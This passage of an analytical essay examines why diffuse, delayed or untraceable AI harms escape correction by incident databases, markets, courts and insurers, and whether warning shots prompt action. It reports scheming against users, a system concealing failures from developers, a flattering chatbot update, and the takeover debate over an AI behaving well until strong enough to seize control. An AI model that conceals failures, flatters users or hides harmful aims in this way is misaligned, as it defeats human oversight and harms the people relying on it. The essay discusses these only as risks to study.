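In both cases the total rose while the technology apparently became safer per use. The chatbot estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, and the researchers' model put only 59 percent weight on the conclusion that these conversations had become safer. Failing to discourage self-harm is also different from causing an injury. But the estimates run to millions of worrying conversations, far more than anything in the public record. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

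### Who responds to a recorded failure

A public record of an AI failure does not guarantee that anyone will correct the fault. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five of these were official statements that a developer or user of the system had volunteered, and they contained promises of improvement but almost no explanation of what had gone wrong.

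Other companies commented only when journalists or regulators asked, and often blamed someone else. After a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model themselves.

Incidents were less likely to draw a response when it was obvious which company was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In 2023, reports that AI-generated nude images of girls were circulating at a New Jersey high school led parents to organise and police to investigate. State politicians promised new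 laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Richards and colleagues think people mobilised partly because the victims had no legal recourse.

This is some evidence against premise 3, because people responded strongly to a harm they could not trace to a culprit. But they knew who the victims were and believed that AI had made the images. The residents of the penalised postcodes would know neither who was harmed nor that AI was involved. The evidence is also weak, because it comes from 48 incidents in an unrepresentative database, and the editors did not apply their own definition of a response consistently.

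### Effects that appear only in statistics

Suppose hospitals normally misdiagnose 2 percent of patients with a certain condition, and an AI tool raises the rate to 2.5 percent. Among 10,000 patients, there will be 250 errors instead of 200. Doctors may be able to identify all 250 patients, but they can't tell which 50 would have received the right diagnosis without the tool. For any one of the 250, the chance that the tool caused the error is only 20 percent. A court that asked whether the tool had "more likely than not" caused the error could reject every claim, even though the tool had harmed 50 people. If the tool also prevented some errors, it would have harmed more than 50 people, but the statistics would show only the net increase.

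A single hospital would probably not notice the increase. If it treated 500 such patients a year, it would expect two or three errors on top of the usual ten, which is well within normal variation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers would need about 14,000 patients treated with the tool and 14,000 treated without it.

Developers often hold the evidence that could settle such questions. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate how common harmful conversations were only because OpenAI had published some relevant figures, and by May 2026 Google had not released comparable ones for Gemini. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked for public reports of AI systems scheming against their users and faced a similar problem. The true rate cannot be known without companies' internal monitoring data, because many users would not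 recognise scheming and professional programmers often cannot share confidential transcripts. If an AI system concealed its failures, even the developer's own records might look normal.

### How companies can prolong doubt

Tobacco companies exploited the gap between statistics and individual cases. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who had other illnesses. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. This was strong evidence about smokers as a group, but no doctor could prove that cigarettes had caused a particular patient's cancer.

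In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the statistics could equally implicate many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research, and some of the money went to studying other possible causes of the disease. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

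This strategy works because a company only has to keep the question open, not prove its product safe. Calling for more research also sounds responsible, and often is. AI developers who point to other causes may well be right, because customers do misuse products and people in distress usually have several problems. One way to tell honest doubt from manufactured doubt is whether the company shares its data and says in advance what result would change its position.

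Doubt about whether AI caused a harm could be easier to sustain than doubt about whether cigarettes cause cancer. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer more than tenfold, while the diagnostic tool in the example above raised the error rate by only a quarter. Small differences in the patients or the hospitals could explain an increase of that size, so a developer could plausibly blame many other causes.

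### When small harms add up

Small harms that nobody traces to AI could do more damage together than separately. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that would kill everyone or permanently cripple humanity. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up.

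To illustrate the idea, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance is almost universal. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to organise help for the unemployed.

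Such a decline might prompt little correction while it is happening. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of banks before the financial crisis. Over several decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did not lead to stricter rules. The banking system as a whole seemed able to withstand shocks until reserves fell too low.

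A good record can hide the decline. Suppose a system can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, a bad year brings a shock of 40, and small harms reduce the system's capacity by 2 units a year. It will survive every bad year for three decades. After that, an ordinary bad year will break it, with no earlier failure to warn of the danger. Investigators might then blame the final shock and overlook the harms that had weakened the system.

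Officials can miss the danger even if they try to be cautious. Vredenburgh considers a rule that forbids choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The rule does not specify whether officials should apply it to each AI product separately or to all of them together. If they apply it separately, each product adds so little risk that the rule never takes effect, even though the combined risk may be high enough to call for restraint.

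Kasirzadeh's scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Damage would have to build up faster than people repair it, and people often do repair it, for example by patching software or retraining workers. The comparison with climate change is also imperfect. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, and much of it stays there for centuries. There is no comparable measurement of a society's resilience, and the effects of a false news story may fade within weeks.

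After the financial crisis, central banks used stress tests more, to estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests similar tests for the systems that AI might weaken, though researchers would first have to develop them. A hospital could start by switching off its AI tools for a day, with extra staff on hand, to see how well it copes without them.

### Whether the harm is real

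A slight risk to each user can add up to a large harm. If a product has a billion users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year, it harms 10,000 people annually. Still, it is often fair to object that a harm nobody can trace may be too small to matter, or may have nothing to do with AI. People have blamed many new technologies for problems that had other causes, and if a harm really is slight, ignoring it may be a calibrated response. To find out whether a product causes a large but hard-to-trace harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

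The most reliable method is a randomised trial. To find out whether coding assistants erode programmers' skills, researchers could give assistants to a random half of a group of programmers and, a year later, test everyone without the assistants. If both halves did equally well, in a study large enough to detect a meaningful difference, that would be good evidence that the assistants had not eroded the programmers' skills.

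Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI is easier but less conclusive. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors may have become less skilled, but changes in their patients or workload could also explain some of the drop. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to rule out those other explanations.

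Researchers can also take advantage of a gradual launch. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. The comparison revealed this harm even though it would have been very hard to trace any one student's depression to Facebook. But the study appeared about 18 years after the launch, when Facebook had billions of users.

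AI companies often release a product to a whole country at once, which leaves nobody to compare its users with. Very rare outcomes, such as suicide, which kills about 14 in 100,000 Americans each year, also require enormous studies. A one-year study would need about 12 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent increase in that rate. Only a large company or a government could run such a study, and assigning people to a chatbot believed to be more dangerous would be unethical. But a company could introduce a new safeguard in some regions before others and let independent researchers compare the suicide rates.

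Discrimination can be easier to test for. Researchers could send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and see whether its model treats them differently, without having to find an applicant whom the model had wrongly refused. It is much harder to test whether many small harms are weakening society as a whole, because AI has spread to almost every country and there is no similar society without it for comparison.

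## What markets, courts and insurers pass on to AI developers

A lender soon notices if its credit model approves people who don't repay, because it loses money. It may never learn that the model unfairly penalises applicants from certain postcodes, since that mistake costs it nothing. Premise 5 is that customers, investors, insurers and courts are no better than anyone else at noticing rare, delayed or untraceable harms, so the company responsible seldom pays for them. The evidence mostly supports this, although investors have sometimes reacted to AI risks before anything went wrong.

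### How a harm can cost a company money

Market feedback reaches a company through four channels, and each depends on somebody knowing something about the harm.

| Channel | How it costs the company | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They leave, or pay less | That the product is harmful, and that a rival's is safer |
| Investors | They sell shares or demand a higher return | That a failure is likely to reduce profits |
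| Courts | They award damages | Who was harmed, who caused it and, in many cases, that the company was careless |
| Insurers | They raise premiums, set conditions or refuse cover | How often such harms occur and how much they cost |

Customers have little reason to react when an AI product harms someone else. A firm that buys AI software to screen job applicants sees the people it hires, but not the good candidates the software rejected. Some customers even want the harmful feature, as with apps that make fake nude images. Lawsuits can protect people who are not customers, and investors and insurers respond largely to what the courts do. If nobody can sue over such a harm, it may not affect the developer's profits, and there is no claim to insure against. As a result, customers, courts, investors and insurers often all fail to discourage the same harm.

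Customer feedback can also make a product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the chatbot had begun flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. Users' complaints helped expose the problem, but OpenAI later said that one probable cause was training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had rewarded the flattery.

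### When liability is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) is the classic account of when the threat of damages makes firms careful enough. In this account, the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when firms understand their own risks better than officials do, have enough money to pay, and expect their victims to sue. It is also fairly cheap to administer, because courts get involved only after an accident, while inspectors must also check firms that never have one. Safety rules work better when the harm could exceed a firm's assets, or when victims are unlikely to sue because they can't trace the harm, it appears years later, or each loses too little to bother.

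*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses most of this mathematically. The socially optimal spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm it would do. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the firm's assets. If *q* is less than 1 or *y* is less than *h*, the firm spends too little.

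The regulator in this model has a different problem. It knows the average harm that firms could do but not the figure for each firm, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Relatively safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. In a numerical example, Shavell supposed that an accident could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm:

| Each firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best minimum spending on care if both apply |
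|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the best policy combines a modest rule with liability. The rule makes every firm take basic care, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms take more. In the last row, adding liability to the rule achieves nothing, because liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the rule requires. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay.

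AI developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability over rules. But developers may still underestimate the danger, and Shavell found that this strengthens the case for rules if the regulator knows better. With an entirely new kind of AI failure, the regulator may not know better, and a rule based on a bad estimate could be wasteful or useless.

### What a disaster would cost the firm

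Shavell's model leaves out delay, but it is easy to add. If a firm's decision leads to a harm *H*, the expected cost to the firm, valued on the day of the decision, is

*q* × min(*H*, *A*) / (1 + *r*)^*T*

where *q* is now the chance of a successful claim, *A* is the firm's assets, *r* is the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future costs, and *T* is the number of years before it pays. Here are two invented cases:

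| | Faulty product | Slow disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (*H*) | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Chance of a successful claim (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Firm's assets (*A*) | More than $10 million | $2 billion |
| Delay (*T*) | 2 years | 20 years |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost to the firm | About $7.4 million | About $89 million |
| Cost as a share of the harm | 74% | 0.9% |

The disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as the faulty product but costs the firm only 12 times as much. The firm can't pay more than $2 billion, which removes four-fifths of the cost. The 30 percent chance of a successful claim reduces the expected cost to $600 million, and discounting over 20 years reduces it to $89 million.

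Society also gives less weight to distant harm. If it discounted at 10 percent, as the firm does, it would count the disaster as a loss of about $1.5 billion today, and the firm's expected cost would be 6 percent of that. If society discounted at 2 percent, the loss would be $6.7 billion, and the firm's expected cost would be 1.3 percent of that. Delay therefore weakens the firm's incentive only to the extent that the firm discounts the future more than society does.

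Suppose the firm could spend $20 million on a safety measure that removed a 1 in 10 chance of the disaster. The measure would save the firm an expected $8.9 million, so the firm would not buy it if it cared only about profit. Yet the measure would prevent about $149 million of expected harm, even after discounting at 10 percent.

The formula leaves out some things that would make a firm more careful, such as lost customers, criminal penalties and its managers' consciences. *A* is also hard to estimate for an AI developer. The largest developers could probably pay $10 billion, but much of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster could eliminate those profits just as the claims arrived.

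Asbestos companies owed victims more than they could pay. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,000 claims against it and many more expected. The trust that took over the claims later had so little money that for some years it paid victims about 5 percent of the value of their claims.

### How investors react

Researchers can use an event study to measure whether investors penalise a company for a failure. They compare the company's share price around the date of the news with the price expected from movements in the wider market. If a share that normally moves with the market falls 1 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the news apparently reduced its value by about 2 percent.

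Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average, and recent failures reduced it more than older ones. Small companies' shares fell further than large companies'. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

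This order is roughly what premise 5 predicts. Customers can often tell when a service gives wrong answers, but someone turned down by a biased model may have no way of knowing it was biased. Still, investors may have been right to expect unfairness to cost these companies less, and the accuracy failures may have done more harm. The study also could not include failures that never became public, so it probably makes investors look more vigilant than they are.

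*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger effect. The shares of the five American companies it examined lost an average of 21 percent relative to expectations. That figure deserves little weight, since unrelated bad news at one or two of the companies could account for much of it. Cyberattacks typically reduce a listed company's value by around 1 percent. But 1 percent of a $500 billion company is $5 billion, which could easily exceed the harm to the victims. For a well-publicised failure at a very large company, the market's penalty may be too large.

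Investors sometimes react to AI risks before a failure occurs. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made investors more aware of AI's promise and dangers. They sorted companies by their existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which partly reflect how well a company manages risks such as data leaks. They left out technology companies, so the results apply to businesses that use AI, not those that develop it.

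Over about two weeks, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies fell 2.9 percent relative to expectations, while shares in the best-rated fifth rose about 1 percent. The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially data privacy and security. Options that pay out if a share price collapses also became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social ratings. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between well-rated and badly rated companies, so the researchers concluded that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk of a disaster.

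ESG ratings reflect many things besides AI, and share prices can move for unrelated reasons over any two weeks. But the pattern recurred in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and news reports linked the decision to disputes over safety. From January 2023 to December 2024, a strategy of buying badly rated companies with high AI exposure and betting against well-rated ones gained about 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as the reward for bearing the risk. It could also mean that investors had been too pessimistic at first.

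These results are the best evidence against premise 5, because they suggest that investors can penalise a company for a harm that has not happened yet. A low share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, which gives it a reason to manage its risks better. But the investors were trying to avoid their own losses. They had good reason to care about privacy because companies that leak personal data already face fines and lawsuits. They would have no such reason to care about a harm that nobody could make the company pay for.

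### Self-driving cars and social media

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the self-driving car industry, where market forces have made AI companies careful, with an industry where they have not. Waymo, the safest of the self-driving car companies, was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its permits. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold the unit in 2020.

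Critics have long accused Tesla of using customers to test unfinished software, yet it remained a very valuable company. Courts have started to impose costs on it. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot. That is a large sum for one crash, but the verdict came more than six years after it.

Social media companies have faced much less pressure. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social problems, and competition has arguably made things worse, since TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the main difference is that harm from cars is easier to attribute. People can usually trace a crash to a vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Transport has also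 had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the car's early decades people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

Four companies are a small sample, and the market was not the only thing that disciplined them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, yet they say Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. They also point out that garment factories, meatpackers and mines competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Their essay therefore supports combining market pressure with rules for traceable harms, and they accept that some uses of AI will turn out more like social media.

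Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that commercial pressure will help keep powerful AI under control. A business would have no use for a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly, and would shut it down long before giving it important work. This argument is persuasive for faults that show up in small tasks, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave, since every satisfied customer would be a reason to trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for. If so, safety in that case depends more on the quality of the tests than on pressure from customers.

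### Contracts or lawsuits

The policy analyst Dean Ball would rely more on contracts than on courts or regulators. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American software companies have mostly escaped liability because their terms of service disclaim it and injury law deals mainly with physical harm. Ball doubts that this will last. Judges could extend liability to AI without new legislation, and a few plaintiffs might win very large sums while others got nothing.

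Ball would instead have AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. The developer might promise a florist generous compensation for errors and offer a hospital much less, since a hospital's risks are greater. In return, the law would protect the developer from injury lawsuits. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and require developers to publish basic safety information. This would let the people who know most about each use decide who bears its risks, and customers would know in advance what they would receive if something went wrong.

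A reader of Hyperdimensional objected that the hardest cases involve people who have not signed a contract. If an AI agent working for one company damages another company's records, the second company may have had no say in the contract governing the agent's use. Ball suggests that contracts could cover such victims, but neither party has much reason to protect outsiders unless the law requires it.

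Ball also concedes that the scheme would not cover catastrophes, such as a pandemic that began by accident in a company's AI-assisted research. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball accepts that liability alone gives firms only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, because the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend not to think about them. Ball, one of the strongest critics of AI liability, therefore agrees with premise 5 about the rarest and largest harms.

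*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different bargain for developers of the most advanced systems. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to take part, and certification would protect them from injury lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The advantage is that somebody would check for danger before harm occurs. But the scheme would weaken the combination that Shavell favoured, in which lawsuits encourage dangerous firms to do more than the rules require. If the certifiers set their standard for preventing misuse too low, developers would have less reason to exceed it.

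Other legal scholars want to make lawsuits more powerful. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers pay for risks they impose on others. He was replying to three scholars who had argued in Lawfare that injury law should mostly fill gaps until the government introduces proper regulation.

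Most proposals for stronger liability would raise *q*, the chance of a successful claim. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes making manufacturers and businesses that deploy AI pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, even if they had been careful. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, prefers to hold developers liable only for carelessness, partly because that takes better account of the benefits AI brings to other people. The European Union revised its product liability law in 2024 to cover software, including AI. For products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, courts may presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

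None of these changes would help victims who don't know that AI was involved, or increase a firm's assets. An article summarised in The ALI Adviser supports making it easier to sue when an AI system malfunctions, but also argues that injury law has basic faults that no change in legal doctrine can cure. To make firms pay for the risk of disasters whose damages they could never afford, Weil has proposed elsewhere that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The firm would then pay while it still had the money. This approach depends on such an accident happening before a disaster does, and on a jury's estimate of how much worse the accident might have been.

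### When insurers improve safety

Compulsory insurance is another way to make a firm pay before a disaster. A firm with $2 billion has little reason to buy $10 billion of cover voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid itself. If the law required full cover, the firm would have to pay regular premiums for a distant loss. But insurance doesn't help victims who can't trace the harm, because an insurer pays only claims that succeed. If the slow disaster in the earlier example had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be $100 million for each year of risk. With a 30 percent chance of a claim succeeding, the insurer's expected payout would be only $30 million, and the premium would be lower still if the insurer expected to pay 20 years later.

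Insurance may also make firms careless, since the insurer will pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers more than offset this carelessness. They can charge risky firms more, inspect them, insist on precautions, pay for safety research, and make each firm bear part of any loss. But they can also charge too little in order to win business, or encourage clients to meet requirements without reducing risk and to conceal information.

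Trout finds that insurers have the most to add when a catastrophe would harm outsiders, because market pressure is weakest there and managers are most likely to underestimate the danger. When the risk is small or a product injures its buyers, lawsuits and lost customers already make firms careful, so insurers have the least to add. AI developers also face strong pressure to release products before their rivals, and a developer that funds safety research bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit.

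For insurers to step in, Trout argues, governments would have to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers would own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would be promising to pay itself. The members of a mutual would have good reason to watch each other, since they would all share the cost of one member's disaster. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the research.

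The American nuclear industry already has an arrangement like this. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The law also limits the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear most of the cost of an enormous accident.

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering businesses for losses caused by faulty AI tools, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. Meanwhile, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, prepared optional clauses that exclude harms from generative AI, for use from January 2026. These decisions are compatible because an insurer can test a customer service chatbot and estimate its error rate, but a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims on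 the same day. Insurers normally rely on their clients not all having accidents at once. Trout notes that standard policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, where insurers could do the most good.

### Which harms companies have reason to correct

Companies will generally fix wrong answers, software faults and interruptions that paying customers notice, as long as those customers can switch to a rival. They also have good reason to prevent physical accidents if the operator is known and has enough money or insurance to pay for the damage. Even then, permits and minimum safety standards help, because a court verdict may take six years.

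Deaths linked to chatbots are a harder case, because families have to find the conversations and persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to the death. Governments can sue over harms that no single victim could pursue, as California has done against OpenAI, but they too need evidence.

Better information would let buyers penalize developers for some other harms. A hospital has no reason to drop a diagnostic tool that slightly raises its error rate if nobody has measured the increase. If the supplier had to publish the results of a large trial, hospitals could choose a safer tool, and the supplier would lose sales even if no patient proved harm in court.

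Information alone would not make developers careful enough about the largest harms. Even if the firm in the slow disaster were certain to face a successful claim and pay it immediately, it would pay only $2 billion of the $10 billion. Premise 5 therefore understates the problem by attributing it only to a weak signal. A developer whose system might do more damage than the developer could pay for will tend to take too little care, even if everyone would know what had happened, unless the law requires precautions or adequate insurance in advance.

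## Whether a visible accident prompts action on larger risks

Governments have often required safety measures only after an accident. Congress passed its first effective steamboat law about a month after the *Henry Clay* burned. Some people who worry about AI hope for a similar AI failure, one bad enough to make governments prevent something much worse. If such failures always came first and always had this effect, the permanent disasters in premise 6 would be less of a problem, because society could learn about them from smaller failures it survived.

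### Warning shots, near misses and fire alarms

A warning shot is a failure that falls short of the worst case but could move society to prevent it. It may be a near miss, or it may do serious harm, like the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which killed people and spread radioactive material across Europe. Some writers use the term more narrowly. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists have used to argue that a technology is dangerous, quotes a definition that includes only global catastrophes.

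In 2017, Yudkowsky used "fire alarm" to mean an event that lets everyone know that everyone else also thinks it is time to act. The event need not do any harm or provide new evidence. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, 75 percent of people sitting alone in a room reported smoke coming in, but only 10 percent did when two other people in the room ignored it. An AI accident might serve as a fire alarm for officials who are already worried but afraid of looking foolish.

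It is hard to say beforehand which events will count as warning shots. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Elmore (2025), *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people who say they are waiting for a warning shot are reasoning in a circle, because they will recognise it only if it convinces them. They could avoid this by stating in advance what an AI system would have to do to change their minds.

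### From one harm to a larger one

A warning shot works only if people generalise from the harm they saw to a different and larger one, and they often don't. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls for oil tankers. Public concern about climate change also rose soon afterwards, but AI Impacts considers this mostly unrelated to the spill. Burning oil was probably much more dangerous than spilling it, but the lesson people drew from the accident was about tankers.

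People can also generalise from an accident to the wrong danger. In the mid-1990s, a fatal brain disease that had spread among British cattle through feed made from animal remains began killing people. Over the next few years, opposition to genetically modified food, which had nothing to do with the disease, rose by ten percentage points or more in many European countries. This reaction may have been partly reasonable, since British officials had said beef was safe and people had reason to trust such assurances less. But modified crops had also just arrived in European shops, so opposition might have grown even without the disease.

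How far someone should generalise from an accident depends on how much more likely the accident would be if the larger danger were real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control, and then some AI agents escape from a test. If an escape is five times as likely when AI is very hard to control, the official should raise the estimate to about 36 percent. If the escape is equally likely either way, perhaps because somebody set up the test badly, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Two officials could therefore agree on every detail of an accident and still draw different conclusions from it.

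Yudkowsky and Soares think this will be a particular problem with superintelligence. They argue that humanity would not survive a serious attempt by a superintelligent system to take over, so any disaster people can learn from will involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people using AI, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to draw the right lesson only if they were already starting to worry about superintelligence.

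Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, similarly argues that a warning shot works only if people already know what kind of event would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. Elmore imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients in various ways. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, most people have stopped paying attention.

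That example is invented, but research on real disasters also suggests that preparation matters. Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland found that earthquakes led to more constructive debate in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised to press for earthquake safety. No comparable group was pressing for hurricane safety at the time.

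### A cyberattack as a test

Some opponents of superintelligence have listed eight conditions that a warning shot should meet, and have applied most of them to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down an essential service.

| Condition | Meaning | Would the cyberattack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | It could plausibly happen | Probably, since similar attacks have happened without AI |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent the worst case | Probably, if it happens soon |
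| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Doubtful, since attacks may worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Doubtful, after years of warnings and films |
| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Probably |
| Producing backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, since many will want AI for defence |
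| Response ready | Somebody has a workable policy prepared | Yes for network security, less so for AI development |

Earlier attacks show how much it matters whether an accident is visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol and hoarded it. Within three weeks the federal government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

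The backlash condition is harder to meet. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. The company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. This is fair, because AI that finds security flaws can also help fix them. But a government that responded to a cyberattack by buying more AI for defence would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

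The list measures how useful an event would be to people who want to stop AI development, not whether it would produce a calibrated response. Someone who thinks stronger defences are the right answer to cyberattacks would call it a success if an attack led to them. The list also requires only that people believe AI caused the harm, so an event could meet that requirement even if the belief were mistaken.

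### Whether smaller failures will come first

AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about whether warning shots are likely. Pessimists argue that an AI system with harmful aims would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, if it knew that people would stop it once they found out. If millions of copies of the same model were in use, they might share those aims and act together, so the first obvious failure could leave people no chance to learn from it.

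Critics of this argument reply that people often deceive each other in small ways, long before any of them could take over a country, and that AI systems will probably do the same. One critic assumed that AI would improve without sudden jumps and that nobody would solve the problem before AI could do serious damage. On those assumptions, the critic guessed at a 90 percent chance of a deception comparable to a crime such as embezzling a company's money and a 60 percent chance of an incident that did major damage, but only a 20 percent chance of an AI system trying and failing to take over the world.

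A defender of the pessimistic view compared an AI takeover to a mutiny. A captain may see plenty of minor disobedience, but sailors who plan to seize the ship will keep quiet until they are strong enough. The critic accepted that there might be no failed takeover, but still expected smaller failures to make people much more careful. The two sides therefore disagreed more about how people would react to small failures than about whether they would occur.

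Changes in how companies develop AI have probably made early failures more likely. Companies replace their models often, so a model with harmful aims might act too soon because it expects its successor to have different aims. Current systems are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its chances of success.

Vredenburgh reports that the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne think a ban on powerful AI is more likely to follow an accident, as restrictions on nuclear power did, than careful reflection by politicians. Vredenburgh agrees where the danger is a single abrupt event. Accidents are less useful for prompting action on accumulative risk, where there may be no serious failure until it is too late.

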